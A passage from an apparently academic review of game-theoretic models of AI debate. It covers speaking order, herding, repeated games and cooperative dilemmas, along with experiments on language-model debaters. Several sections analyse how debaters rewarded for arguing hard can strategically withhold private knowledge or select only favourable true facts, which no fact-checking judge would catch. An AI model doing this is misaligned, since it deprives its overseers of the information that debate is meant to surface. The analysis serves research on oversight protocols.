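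Liu and colleagues used only four stories and never reversed the order within a story. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the culprit was easier to spot in the first pair, the same figures could appear even if order had no effect. The large number of participants doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the measurements for these four stories more precise but provides little evidence about others.

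Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, provide the cleanest evidence of the three because they reversed the speaking order while keeping the models and questions fixed. One strong model and two copies of a weaker one discussed 798 multiple-choice questions for four rounds, and a majority vote decided the answer. The experiment covered ten combinations of models. Xu and colleagues measured influence on questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed when answering alone and the group adopted one of the two answers. The strong model's answer prevailed in 79.84 per cent of these cases when it spoke first and 58.83 per cent when it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.78 per cent with the strong model first and 66.43 per cent with it last.

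Speaking first gave these models more influence but no payoff, since they were not rewarded for winning. The influence probably arises because later speakers defer to what they have read. Telling the strong model to be less agreeable when it spoke last raised its influence by 9.55 percentage points and the group's accuracy by 1.64 points. Xu and colleagues contrast their result with work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that later viewpoints carried more weight when the models had written them independently. Speaking early may therefore help a model by shaping what the others write, while speaking late may help because its text is the most recent in the reader's context.

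The effect of speaking order can also fade during a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate (2025)* tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. In debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three agents leaned right in the early rounds if the Republican opened, and left if the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan agent or the neutral one had opened.

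These experiments measured persuasion, but they did not vary a bonus for arguing hard or split the knowledge needed for a joint answer between the debaters. Their results are therefore consistent with any value of λ*. A designer could find that second speakers win 60 per cent of debates and correct for it with compensation points without learning whether the debaters would share what they know.

### Reputation as a reason to keep quiet

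Speaking order can matter even if nobody wants to win. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) models a committee of experts who each speak once, in turn, before somebody else makes a decision. The question has two possible answers, such as guilty and innocent. Each expert has private evidence that points to the right answer with a known probability r. The experts care only about seeming well informed once the truth comes out, not about which decision is made, and they have no private knowledge of their own ability.

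An expert in this position reports its evidence honestly only if the current belief lies between 1 − r and r. Suppose the listeners had no prior leaning, and an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time says "guilty", so they now put the probability of guilt at 0.8. The next expert is right 70 per cent of the time and has evidence of innocence. It combines the two and puts the probability of guilt at 0.63. Saying "innocent" would probably turn out to be wrong and make the expert look incompetent, so it says "guilty" too, which economists call *herding*. The listeners know it would have said "guilty" whatever its evidence, so they learn nothing from its statement.

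Herding does no harm with only two experts, because the better expert's evidence would have outweighed the other's anyway, but it can do harm with three. If an expert who is right 72 per cent of the time joins the two and the best expert speaks first, the other two repeat its view and the decision is right 80 per cent of the time. If the three instead speak in order of increasing reliability, the first two report honestly. If they agree, the third speaker cannot change the decision. If they disagree, the third speaker reports honestly and determines the decision. The decision then follows the majority of the three pieces of evidence and is right 83 per cent of the time.

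Hearing the least expert first is an old rule, but Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that it is not always best. They cite the Talmud, under which the lesser judges of the Sanhedrin gave their opinions first in capital cases. In their example, four experts have chances of being right of 62.5, 64.3, 73.5 and 83.3 per cent. Suppose the first three have evidence of guilt and the fourth has evidence of innocence. Together, their evidence puts the probability of guilt at 62.5 per cent. If they speak in order of expertise, the first two say "guilty" and the listeners' belief in guilt rises to 75 per cent. That is just too high for the third expert to contradict credibly, so the listeners ignore the third expert's statement. The fourth says "innocent", the belief falls to 37.5 per cent, and the committee acquits. If the fourth expert speaks before the third, the belief is already down to 37.5 per cent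 when the third speaks. The listeners then take the third expert's evidence into account, and the committee convicts.

Sometimes no speaking order gets every expert to reveal what they know. Suppose five experts are so close in ability that any three together outweigh the other two. Once the first two agree, no single expert is reliable enough to contradict them, so the remaining three repeat what they have heard. If all three had contrary evidence, the committee makes the wrong decision. Choosing each speaker based on what earlier speakers said does not help. Ottaviani and Sørensen also give a case in which making one member better informed leads to worse decisions, even after the chair rearranges the order.

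Having the experts report simultaneously solves the problem if the listeners begin with no leaning, because no expert has heard another's report to follow. If the listeners have a leaning, speaking in turn can be better. Suppose the initial belief in guilt is 0.7, one expert is right 75 per cent of the time and the other 65 per cent. If they report simultaneously, the weaker expert will say "guilty" whatever its evidence. If the stronger expert speaks first and says "innocent", the belief drops to 0.44 and the weaker one can report honestly. If the stronger expert says "guilty", the weaker one's evidence could not have changed the decision.

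In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the first speaker has the least reason to hide what it knows and later speakers suppress their evidence, which is the reverse of Young's game. Lowering the bonus for forceful argument would not help, because the model has no such bonus. The problem does not depend on career concerns either. They point out that their experts behave as if they simply stated whichever answer they thought more likely, so a designer who rewarded each debater for the accuracy of its own verdict would create the same incentive to herd.

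Xu and colleagues' groups did worse when the strong model spoke last, but this does not necessarily count against hearing the weakest expert first, because the two settings treat expertise differently. Ottaviani and Sørensen's decision maker knows how reliable each expert is and weighs their statements accordingly, so a strong expert who speaks last can overturn two weaker ones. In a majority vote among three, the strong model has one vote however good its evidence is, and it has to persuade at least one of the others to change its answer.

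## Withholding and repeated play in longer debates

Most debate protocols give each side several turns. A debater can then share its knowledge in pieces and stop if it gets nothing back, which might make sharing less risky. Young's model covers this gradual sharing but not the debaters' reasons for continuing or stopping. The theory of repeated games, which does address those reasons, suggests that repetition can restore sharing when debaters take points from each other, but gives them little reason to share when each gets a bonus from the designer for arguing hard.

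### Handing over knowledge in pieces

In Young's model of a longer debate, model B reveals one direction of its private knowledge in each round, and model A can use that direction in its own answers from then on. The best joint score stays the same throughout because it already includes B's knowledge, but the score A could reach alone rises. The transfer is complete when A can reach the joint score without B, at which point η, the value of what only B knows, is zero.

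Proposition 18 covers a cooperative B, which always reveals the direction that would help A's score most. If B's knowledge adds m independent directions to A's, B needs at most m rounds to share them. Suppose A scores 0.5 alone, the joint score is 1, and B knows three further directions of equal value. Revealing one direction per round raises A's score to 0.707, then 0.866, then 1.

For a B that holds back, Young defines the *revelation rate*

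γ = ⟨w, d⟩² / ⟨w, d*⟩²,

where w is the judge's standard, d is the direction B reveals, and d* is the most useful direction it could have revealed. A γ of 1 means that B is fully forthcoming, and a γ of 0 means that it reveals only things that make no difference to the score. According to Proposition 19, if γ never falls below some positive level, A still learns everything eventually, but the number of rounds needed is of the order of m/γ. If γ is zero in every round, A learns nothing of value.

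### How long a debater can hide what it knows

The limit of m rounds for a cooperative debater is correct but much higher than necessary. Young lets B reveal any direction in its private knowledge, including a mixture of several pieces. When the score is linear and the subspaces are at right angles, one such mixture provides all the value. In the example, an honest B reveals an equal mixture of the three pieces in the first round, which raises A's score from 0.5 to 1. One round would also be enough with three hundred pieces. The model doesn't require B to explain each piece separately, but if it did, perhaps because one speech is too short for all of them, more rounds would help.

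Young's definition requires the revealed direction to lie inside B's subspace and at right angles to everything A knows. If the subspaces are not at right angles, B may have no such direction. This happens, for example, when A and B know one direction each, 60 degrees apart. The natural fix is to let B reveal only the part of its knowledge that is new to A, and then one round is enough again.

There is also a limit on withholding. Since every revelation has to be new to A, B uses up one of its m directions in each round. It can start with directions that are worthless to the judge, but after m − 1 rounds only the valuable one remains. For the example with three directions, A's score develops as follows:

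| Rounds completed | B reveals the best mixture | B reveals one piece per round | B starts with γ = 0.5 | B hides as long as it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.791 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.901 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Proposition 19 does not fit well with this, because if B has ten private directions and γ is 0.1, it allows about a hundred rounds, although B runs out of new things to say after ten. γ also cannot stay at zero, because in the last of the m rounds the only direction left is also the best one. To withhold for longer, B must be able to repeat itself or say nothing. Real debaters can do both, so the conclusion that complete withholding prevents any transfer still holds, but it is then true by definition.

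Young predicts from the two propositions that models fine-tuned from the same base should need only short debates, because few directions separate them, while models with different pretraining data should benefit from longer ones. The prediction may well be right, but the geometry doesn't support it, since one honest round is enough in either case. The useful number of rounds would depend on how much a debater can explain in one turn and how much its opponent can take in. Young concedes that the absorption process is stylized and that a model reading an argument may form new associations in ways the process leaves out.

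### From the bonus to the revelation rate

Young asserts, but does not derive, that debaters reveal honestly when the adversarial bonus is below the threshold λ*, and that γ drops abruptly to zero above it. The rounds in the dynamic model have no payoffs, and the game that produced λ* gave each debater a single choice between two actions.

A derivation would have to say what a debater earns by revealing part of its knowledge. Here is one simple possibility. B receives the final score, plus a bonus that shrinks in proportion to the share of its private value (measured by η²) that it reveals. If B reveals a share x in the example, its payoff is

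√(0.25 + 0.75x) + λ(1 − x).

Each further bit of knowledge raises the score by less than the one before, so B often does best to stop partway:

| Bonus λ | Share of private value revealed | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 19% | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | none | 0.50 |

If B had to reveal everything or nothing, it would switch to revealing nothing at a bonus of 0.5. When it can reveal a part, it starts to hold back at 0.375 and stops revealing anything at 0.75. The abrupt drop therefore seems to come from having only two actions. With partial disclosure, a falling score would give a designer some warning, but the largest safe bonus is smaller.

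A debater with a low γ does not need to lie. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that an honest debater can still choose which true facts to mention, how to word them and when to bring them up. They use a debate protocol with cross-examination to quantify a trade-off between task success and disclosure about a hidden variable. They are concerned with debaters that reach the correct verdict while pursuing some other aim, whereas Young's debaters make the answer itself worse. In both cases, a judge who checked every statement for accuracy would find nothing wrong.

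### Repetition when the designer pays the bonus

Suppose the same two debaters meet repeatedly, with a new question each time. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the weight a debater gives to the next debate relative to the present one. It can also represent the probability that there will be a next debate. A debater that argues hard in one debate then has to consider how its opponent will treat it in the next.

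The debaters must not know which debate is the last. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this crucial for cooperation between rational players. In a known final debate, the debaters have no future cooperation to protect, so they play it as a one-off. They then have none to protect in the debate before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier debate. Language models seem to keep cooperating if they aren't told when play will end. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma without telling them how long it would last, cooperation averaged between 89 and 95 per cent through round 15. Cooperation across turns within one debate is less promising, because most protocols fix the number of turns in advance.

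With Young's bonus, an open end does not help much. A debater that always argues hard gets at least S + λ per debate, whatever its opponent does. If the bonus λ is above R − S, which is 8 in the running example, this is more than the R it would get by sharing in every debate. At a bonus of 9, for example, always arguing hard pays at least 11, while always sharing pays 10. No threat can therefore make permanent sharing attractive, however patient the debaters are. They could in theory agree to share in half of their debates, for an average of 12.5, but they would have no reason to, because never sharing pays 15.

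Between the two thresholds, the standard threat in repeated games doesn't work as a punishment. That threat is to stop cooperating for good if the other player ever defects. At a bonus of 5, mutual sharing yields 10 and mutual hard argument yields 11, so carrying out the threat would increase the defector's payoff.

Wen (2002), in *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games*, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than its *effective minimax*, roughly the lowest payoff its opponents can force on it. At a bonus of 5, one other threat is for the second mover to answer hard argument by sharing, which would muddle the answer and leave the first mover with 7. But carrying out this threat would leave the second mover with 2 instead of 11, and the pair would need some way to compensate it later. It is hard to see why two debaters would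 arrange this to protect an outcome that both like less than arguing hard.

### Repetition when debaters take points from each other

Repetition is more useful when arguing hard takes λ points from an opponent that shares. If λ is above 8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both debaters then do worse when they both argue hard than when they both share, so a return to hard argument is a real punishment.

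Suppose both debaters follow the strategy known as *grim trigger*: share as long as both have always shared, and otherwise argue hard forever. The second mover is the one with something to gain from breaking the arrangement. By sharing in every debate it gets R each time. By arguing hard against a first mover that has just shared, it gets S + λ once and P in every later debate. Sharing is at least as good if

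R / (1 − δ) ≥ S + λ + δP / (1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (S + λ − R) / (S + λ − P).

With a transfer of 9, the right-hand side is (11 − 10)/(11 − 6), or 0.2, so a one-in-five chance of another debate is enough to deter the second mover. The first mover needs no deterrent, because the second mover would see its hard argument and answer at once, leaving the first mover with 6 instead of 10.

| Transfer λ | Smallest δ that sustains sharing | Average number of debates at that δ |
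|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 9 |

The condition is the same if the debaters speak simultaneously. Ghidoni and Suetens, in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, give the general version for any prisoner's dilemma as the temptation payoff minus the reward payoff, divided by the temptation payoff minus the punishment payoff. Meeting the condition makes sharing possible but does not guarantee it, because arguing hard in every debate is still an equilibrium.

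Taking turns may affect which of the two equilibria the debaters reach. Ghidoni and Suetens calculate how confident a player must be that its partner will play a cooperative strategy before doing the same is the better choice. By their formula, with a transfer of 9, a debater who speaks simultaneously must be 81 per cent confident when δ is 0.5 and 27 per cent confident when δ is 0.9. Taking turns removes the need for this confidence, as it does in a single debate, provided the first mover knows what the second mover wants.

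Their experiment with 540 people supports this. Each person played 50 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a known probability δ of continuing after each round. When incentives to cooperate were intermediate, taking turns raised cooperation in the opening round by about 40 percentage points. It made no significant difference when δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, or when the incentive to cooperate was already strong. Second movers returned cooperation between 44 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the payoffs and δ, and some individuals almost always defected even when it cost them money.

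Language models also appear to respond to the prospect of future rounds. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested models in a donation game, where one player decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to help another, with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Most models, especially reasoning models, cooperated more at higher discount factors. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four social dilemmas and found that all six consistently defected when they played only once. Repetition produced cooperation, but this deteriorated drastically when players kept meeting new partners. A designer who draws a fresh pair of debaters for each question should probably expect behavior closer to one-off play.

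If the developer rewards each debate separately during training, later debates do not affect the reward for the current one, so δ is effectively zero and even the low threshold of 0.2 is not met. Grim trigger also requires that each debater can tell whether the other has shared. This is easy when there are only two actions and both are visible, but in a real debate, an opponent that is hiding a fact may look exactly like one that never knew it.

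### Rivals who need each other's next idea

The economist Jeremy Stein proposed a different reason for rivals to share, which does not rely on detecting and punishing withholding. In his 2008 model, two competitors take turns. The first has an idea and can share it or keep it. If it shares the idea, the second has a probability p of thinking of an improvement, which it can also share or keep, and so on. Neither can think of the next idea without hearing the last one. The conversation ends when one of them has no new idea or pretends to have none.

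Ideas are worth money because they reduce the cost of making a product. A player with n ideas can make it for βⁿ, where β is between 0 and 1, and customers will pay up to 1. Each player has a fraction 1 − θ of its market to itself, and the rivals compete on price for the remaining fraction θ. A player with n ideas, facing a rival with k, therefore earns

(1 − θ)(1 − βⁿ) + θ max(βᵏ − βⁿ, 0).

In the contested part of the market a player earns something only if it knows more than its rival. Keeping the latest idea secures that lead. Passing it on gives up the lead in exchange for a chance of hearing the next idea. Honest exchange can be an equilibrium if

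pβ ≥ θ.

It helps if the rival is likely to have something to add (high p), if later ideas are worth nearly as much as earlier ones (high β), and if the two compete for few of the same customers (low θ).

Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung (2019), in *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information*, tested a version of this model in the laboratory, with β at 3/4, θ at 3/8 and a market worth 400. A player who keeps the opening idea earns 100. If both players always share and have a 90 per cent chance of finding each next idea, sharing the opening idea is worth about 192. If the chance is 50 per cent, sharing is worth 100, so the player is indifferent. Stronger competition also lowers the value of sharing. With the chance at 90 per cent, raising θ to 0.5 reduces it to about 154, and above 0.675 the conversation never starts.

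The condition does not depend on how many ideas the two players have already exchanged, so competition in this two-player version either prevents the conversation or lets it run until somebody gets stuck. Competition has a more gradual effect when there are more than two rivals. Stein also considers a line of competitors in which the second, after talking to the first, decides whether to approach a third. The latest idea contains all the earlier ones, so sharing it with the third player gives away everything. With p at 0.5 and β at 0.95, the second player shares the result only if the first conversation produced at most six ideas when θ is 0.1, three when θ is 0.2, and two when θ is 0.3, so the best-developed ideas stay with the fewest people.

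As with grim trigger, there is a second equilibrium, in which nobody shares anything. In the experiment, 89 per cent of first movers shared their opening idea when both players had a 90 per cent chance of finding the next one, compared with 59 per cent when both had a 50 per cent chance. First movers were also more likely to share if they believed the rival meant to share in return, and Ganglmair and colleagues found that this belief had a larger effect than the rival's ability. Debaters may similarly withhold knowledge from a capable opponent because they doubt its intentions.

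A player can also hold valuable information that does not depend on the conversation. In *Conversation with secrets* (Ganglmair and Tarantino, 2014), one player holds a secret that would shift the payoffs in its favor. That player discloses the secret if doing so stops the other from ending the conversation early. Competition increases the pressure to disclose early but also makes the conversation harder to sustain.

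Stein's mechanism suits a debate in which each argument builds on the last, such as two systems developing a long proof, but not an answer made of two fixed halves. In the example of the unlicensed drug, neither debater has anything to add once the pharmacology and the law have both been stated. Under the laboratory payoffs, the second debater would earn about 109 by completing the answer and 137.5 by withholding its half. The first debater foresees this and so expects 62.5 for sharing and 100 for silence. As a result, neither says anything useful. Young's debaters can do better at a low bonus only because both receive the judge's score for the joint answer.

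Rivals without a common score need to always have something left to exchange. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) reaches a related conclusion in a repeated game whose players hold private information. Most of the exchange can happen early, but disclosure has to be gradual and open-ended. Young's cooperative debater instead reveals all its valuable knowledge in the first round. This is the best policy if the other debater will cooperate anyway, but a debater that relies on reciprocity would give up its only way to get information in return.

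## Debaters who want the truth but dislike changing their minds

In the models discussed so far, debaters withhold knowledge to gain something, such as a bonus, a prize or a lead over a rival. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, by Toby Handfield, Julián Garcia, Christian Hilbe and Shang Long Yeo, models two debaters who get no such reward. Both want true beliefs, but cooperation can still fail because they dislike changing their minds. The paper concerns rational debate in general, and its examples come from human discussion.

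### Arguments that eliminate positions

The debaters disagree about a fixed list of propositions. A *position* assigns "true" or "false" to every proposition, so three propositions allow 2³ = 8 positions. One position is the truth, but the debaters don't know which. Each debater starts from a random position.

An argument has two premises and a conclusion. For example, "if X is true and Y is false, then Z is true" eliminates any position in which X is true but Y and Z are both false. Eliminated positions never become available again. A debater who held one moves to the remaining position that requires the fewest changes of view, choosing at random if there is a tie. In the basic version of the model, no argument can eliminate the true position.

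The model draws a speaker at random for each turn, and after each turn the debate continues with probability δ. With δ at 0.8, a debate lasts four turns on average, though it ends early if only the truth is left or if neither debater has a valid argument to make. Each debater's payoff is

u = w·v − d,

where v is the number of true beliefs it holds at the end, d is the number of times it changed its view on a proposition, and w is its *truth weight*. A debater with a truth weight of 4.5 would accept four changes of view in return for one more true belief, but not five.

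### Seventeen ways to argue

A debater chooses one strategy for the whole debate. The strategy specifies where the premises and the conclusion come from, with four options for each: statements the speaker believes, statements the opponent believes, a set with at least one statement the speaker rejects, or a set with at least one statement the opponent rejects. This gives sixteen strategies. The seventeenth is to exit, in which case no debate takes place.

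Handfield and colleagues sort the strategies into four groups. The two *bold* strategies use one debater's views and force that debater to move every time, unless it already holds the truth. The six *conservative* strategies also use one debater's views but never force that debater to move. The six *compromising* strategies combine both debaters' views and sometimes force one of them to move. The three *refusenik* strategies, which include exit, never force either debater to move.

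Five of the sixteen arguing strategies matter most for the results:

| Strategy | Premises | Conclusion | Who may have to move | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refuting | speaker believes them | speaker rejects it | the speaker, always | bold |
| Opponent-refuting | opponent believes them | opponent rejects it | the opponent, always | bold |
| Bridging | speaker believes them | opponent believes it | the speaker, sometimes | compromising |
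| Probing | speaker rejects at least one | opponent rejects it | the opponent, sometimes | compromising |
| Fortifying | speaker believes them | speaker believes it | the opponent, sometimes | conservative |

Suppose that X, Y and Z are all true. Ana uses the self-refuting strategy and starts with only X right (TFF, for true, false, false). Ben uses the bridging strategy and starts with only X wrong (FTT). Their debate might go like this:

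| Turn | Argument | Eliminates | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | TFF | FTT |
| 1 | Ana: if X is true and Y is false, Z is true | TFF | FFF | FTT |
| 2 | Ana: if X and Y are false, Z is true | FFF | FTF | FTT |
| 3 | Ben: if X is false and Z is true, Y is true | FFT | FTF | FTT |
| 4 | Ana: if X is false and Y is true, Z is true | FTF | TTF | FTT |
| 5 | Ben: if Y and Z are true, X is true | FTT | TTF | TTT |

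On the first turn, Ana could have moved to a position with two true beliefs, but the random choice takes her to one with none. By the time Ben has to move, the two false positions next to his own are gone, so his only change of view takes him straight to the truth.

With a truth weight of 4.5, Ana ends with 2 × 4.5 − 3 = 6 and Ben with 12.5. Both gain from debating, because they would have had 4.5 and 9 if they had refused. With a truth weight of 2.5, Ben still gains (6.5 instead of 5), but Ana loses (2 instead of 2.5).

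Ben's advantage comes from moving late. A debater who refutes its own random starting position on the first turn adds, on average, only 1/8 to its probability of holding a true belief, but changes its view with probability 7/8, so a one-turn debate is worth having only if the debater's truth weight is above 7. If every other false position has already been refuted, each change of view corrects a mistake, and refuting its own position is worthwhile at any truth weight above 1. The ideal partner, as Handfield and colleagues describe it, would therefore refute the other false positions first and the debater's own position last. Each debater would like a partner who does this, but has less incentive to do it for its partner.

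### Calculating the payoffs

With three propositions, Handfield and colleagues can calculate the expected payoffs exactly. The state of a debate consists of the positions still available and the two that the debaters hold, which gives 2,816 possible states. For each pair of strategies, they calculate the probability of moving from any state to any other in one turn. In the example, the probability of the final move is 1/4 because Ben has an even chance of being the speaker and, if he is, an even chance of choosing an argument that eliminates his own position rather than one that repeats turn 3.

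These probabilities form a matrix M, and the process is a *Markov chain*, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one. If y₀ lists the probabilities of the starting states and I is the identity matrix, the probabilities of the final states are

(1 − δ) y₀ (I − δM)⁻¹.

A similar sum gives the expected number of changes of view. Four propositions would require about 2.5 million states, so for larger debates Handfield and colleagues ran at least 200,000 simulated debates for each pair of strategies. They then looked for Nash equilibria.

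### From prisoner's dilemma to no dilemma

Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, proposed a definition of a cooperative dilemma because they found little agreement on the term's meaning. The test in the debate paper extends their framework. As usual, debaters must do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, and each must benefit when the other cooperates, but a condition on equilibria replaces the greed and fear conditions. Cooperation must be part of a combination of strategies that maximizes the debaters' average payoff, and defection must appear in an equilibrium that does not maximize it.

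The results for δ = 0.8 depend on the truth weight:

| Truth weight | Highest average payoff | Equilibria without randomizing | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | both probe | both exit; one exits and the other fortifies | prisoner's dilemma (probing or fortifying) |
| 3.5 | one probes, one refutes the opponent | both exit; one refutes itself and the other bridges | stag hunt (probing or bridging); snowdrift (bold or bridging) |
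| 4.5 | one refutes itself, one bridges | both exit; one refutes itself and the other bridges | snowdrift (bold or bridging) |
| 9.5 | both refute themselves | both exit; both refute themselves | none |

(Each combination in the second column has an equally good mirror image, because speakers are chosen at random and it makes no difference which debater delivers an argument.)

In each dilemma, the cooperative strategy does more to uncover the truth. For instance, from any pair of positions, a fortifying debater can eliminate at most three false positions, while a probing debater can eliminate up to six. The standard for cooperation rises with the truth weight. Bridging counts as defection at truth weights of 3.5 and 4.5 because the alternative is a bold strategy, which always forces someone to reconsider.

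Each of these dilemmas covers only two strategies, but the debaters have seventeen. At a truth weight of 2.5, in both equilibria at least one debater exits and nobody argues, although the prisoner's dilemma would lead us to expect both to fortify. At 3.5, two probing debaters would be in equilibrium if bridging were their only alternative, as in any stag hunt. With all seventeen strategies available, at least one of them would gain by switching to another strategy, so trusting each other would not be enough to keep them probing.

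The snowdrift game at 4.5 is a doubtful case. The only listed equilibrium in which anyone bridges is also one of the combinations with the highest average payoff, so the listed equilibria don't meet the paper's test. The dilemma would have to come from an equilibrium in which the debaters randomize. Peña and colleagues avoid this problem in their later work by considering only games in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, a condition this game doesn't meet.

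Mutual exit is an equilibrium at every truth weight, even 9.5, because a debater whose partner has left cannot argue alone. After mutual exit, half of each debater's beliefs are true on average. Still, the debaters' interests never conflict completely. Handfield and colleagues removed strategies that a debater would never have reason to use and compared how the two debaters ranked the remaining outcomes. The rankings were always positively correlated, and more strongly in longer debates.

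### When caring more about the truth lowers accuracy

Debaters with a higher truth weight often end up with more true beliefs, since those who care little about the truth refuse to argue and those who care a great deal refute themselves. But Handfield and colleagues found a narrow region where accuracy falls as the truth weight rises. It lies between the weights at which debaters refuse to argue and those at which one is bold and the other compromises.

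They report that no equilibrium in this region has both debaters sticking to one strategy. (Mutual exit is always such an equilibrium, so this must refer to the game after they removed weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.) As in matching pennies, at least one debater would do better by switching from any fixed pair of strategies, so the debaters randomize. A debater is willing to randomize only if its options are equally good, and the opponent's behavior makes them so.

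A much simpler game shows how this can reduce accuracy. Ana can reconsider her view, which lowers her utility by 1, or leave it alone. Ben can help or block. If Ana reconsiders and Ben helps, she gains one true belief, which is worth w to her. Ben, for his own reasons, prefers to block when she reconsiders and help when she doesn't.

| | Ben helps | Ben blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reconsiders | w − 1, 0 | −1, 1 |
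| Ana leaves her view alone | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ben is indifferent if Ana reconsiders half the time. Ana is indifferent if Ben helps with probability 1/w, because the expected benefit of reconsidering then offsets her dislike of it. If w is 2, Ben helps half the time and Ana gains a true belief in a quarter of their encounters. If she cares twice as much about the truth, so that w is 4, Ben helps only a quarter of the time and she gains a true belief in an eighth of their encounters.

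When several equilibria remained, Handfield and colleagues chose the one with the most accurate beliefs. The fall also appeared when they instead chose the one with the highest payoffs, so the result does not depend on a pessimistic choice of equilibrium. It does assume that debaters reach an equilibrium of this kind. They would not have to randomize deliberately, since John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that small private differences in what players want can produce the same frequencies. But a debater that learned slowly or followed a habit might not respond to its opponent's higher truth weight.

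### Why errors lead debaters to refuse

In an extended version of the model, debaters sometimes make invalid arguments that eliminate the truth. A parameter α sets the weight of invalid arguments relative to valid ones. If a debater has only invalid arguments, it uses one with probability α and otherwise passes.

Bold debaters are especially vulnerable to losing a true belief because they keep arguing when they are right. A self-refuting debater who holds the truth has only invalid arguments available, and with α at 0.1, it has a 41 per cent chance of arguing itself out of the truth within five of its own turns. After that, neither debater can ever hold the complete truth, and more arguments may take them further from it. Less argumentative strategies can reach a stalemate, which in a long debate may preserve a true belief that more argument would have overturned.

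Errors therefore reduce what a debater can expect to gain from arguing, but the debater still has to change its mind whenever an argument eliminates its position. Debate becomes worthwhile only at a higher truth weight, and exit becomes the best strategy over much more of the range that Handfield and colleagues examined. Debaters who still take part use compromising and conservative strategies more often. Even somebody who values the truth could thus reasonably refuse to debate when arguments are unreliable.

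### How the temptation differs from Young's

In Young's game, the designer's bonus creates the temptation. Handfield's debaters receive no bonus that a designer could withdraw, but each is tempted to leave the reconsidering to the other. This temptation changes form as the truth weight rises, rather than disappearing at a single threshold, and at some weights it makes the outcome worse.

Speaking order is central to Young's game but has no role here, because each debater chooses a strategy without seeing the other's and each turn goes to a random speaker. Handfield and colleagues took the framework from Gregor Betz, whose debaters strictly alternate, but dropped alternation because it would have doubled the number of states. At a truth weight of 4.5, a debater that could commit to a strategy first would do best to choose bridging and leave the other to refute itself.

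Above Young's threshold, both debaters like the result and only the designer loses. At a truth weight of 2.5, Handfield's debaters refuse to argue and lose too, since they would get more on average if both probed. At 4.5, the result is closer to Young's. One debater refutes itself and the other bridges, which gives the pair its highest average payoff, but two self-refuting debaters would have held more true beliefs. This is a loss for an observer who cares only about accuracy, though Handfield and colleagues call it modest. The debater who bridges also gets more than the other, whereas Young's debaters are equally well off.

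### What AI debaters would need to have in common with the model

Handfield and colleagues do not claim that their model describes AI systems. It would describe AI debaters only if changing an answer left them worse off. A designer could arrange this deliberately by awarding w points for each correct answer and deducting one for each revision. It could also happen by accident if a judge gave lower marks to debaters who changed sides.

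Language models often keep their first answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 political and social questions. The models' first and last answers matched in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons. Telling the models to be hostile instead of friendly cut the share of replies that expressed strong agreement from at least 70.7 per cent to at most 19.3 per cent, so what they said about each other's arguments was a poor guide to whether they would change their own answers. However, these were questions of opinion, so the models had no correct answer to weigh against a dislike of changing their minds.

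Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested something closer to a dislike of changing one's mind. They asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then in most conditions showed it advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5 per cent when it could not. A dislike of changing one's mind would have this effect, since a model cannot try to stay consistent with an answer it doesn't see. But they also found that models gave opposing advice more weight than the rules of probability justify, whereas a dislike of change would lead models to give it too little.

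In debates on logic problems, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents in a minority were more likely to keep a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. The paper treats this as a bias towards the agents' initial stance. Agents may also find it easier to confirm a correct answer than to find the error in a wrong one.

None of these experiments shows that the language models were weighing accuracy against a dislike of changing their answers. A language model that repeats its answer after a sound refutation also does something Handfield's model rules out, because the debaters in it always abandon a refuted position. Their dislike of change affects only which arguments they make and whether they argue at all.

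In the basic version of the model, the debaters never make an invalid argument, so they must have some way to tell which arguments are valid. A debater with that ability could find the truth alone, because the truth is the one position that no valid argument eliminates. Handfield's debaters don't notice this because their strategies depend only on the positions they currently hold, but a capable AI system might. Neither debater has private knowledge that the other needs, so Handfield's model cannot represent the compositional case at the center of Young's.

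Handfield's model also has no judge. Qian distinguishes debates that help a judge assess answers from debates meant to improve the debaters' own answers, and the model fits the second kind much better. With a judge, two debaters who never change their minds might still expose each other's mistakes, and the judge could reach a truth that neither accepts.

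## What experiments with language models show

For Young's prediction to hold in practice, two models must be able to produce a better answer together than either can alone, and a reward for arguing hard must stop them from doing so. Training must also bring them to the equilibrium, and the judge must recognize the combined answer. Experiments with language models bear on each condition separately. None of the experiments described here gives debaters with different knowledge a bonus for arguing hard and varies its size, so nobody has yet measured λ*.

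### Telling debaters to compete or to collaborate

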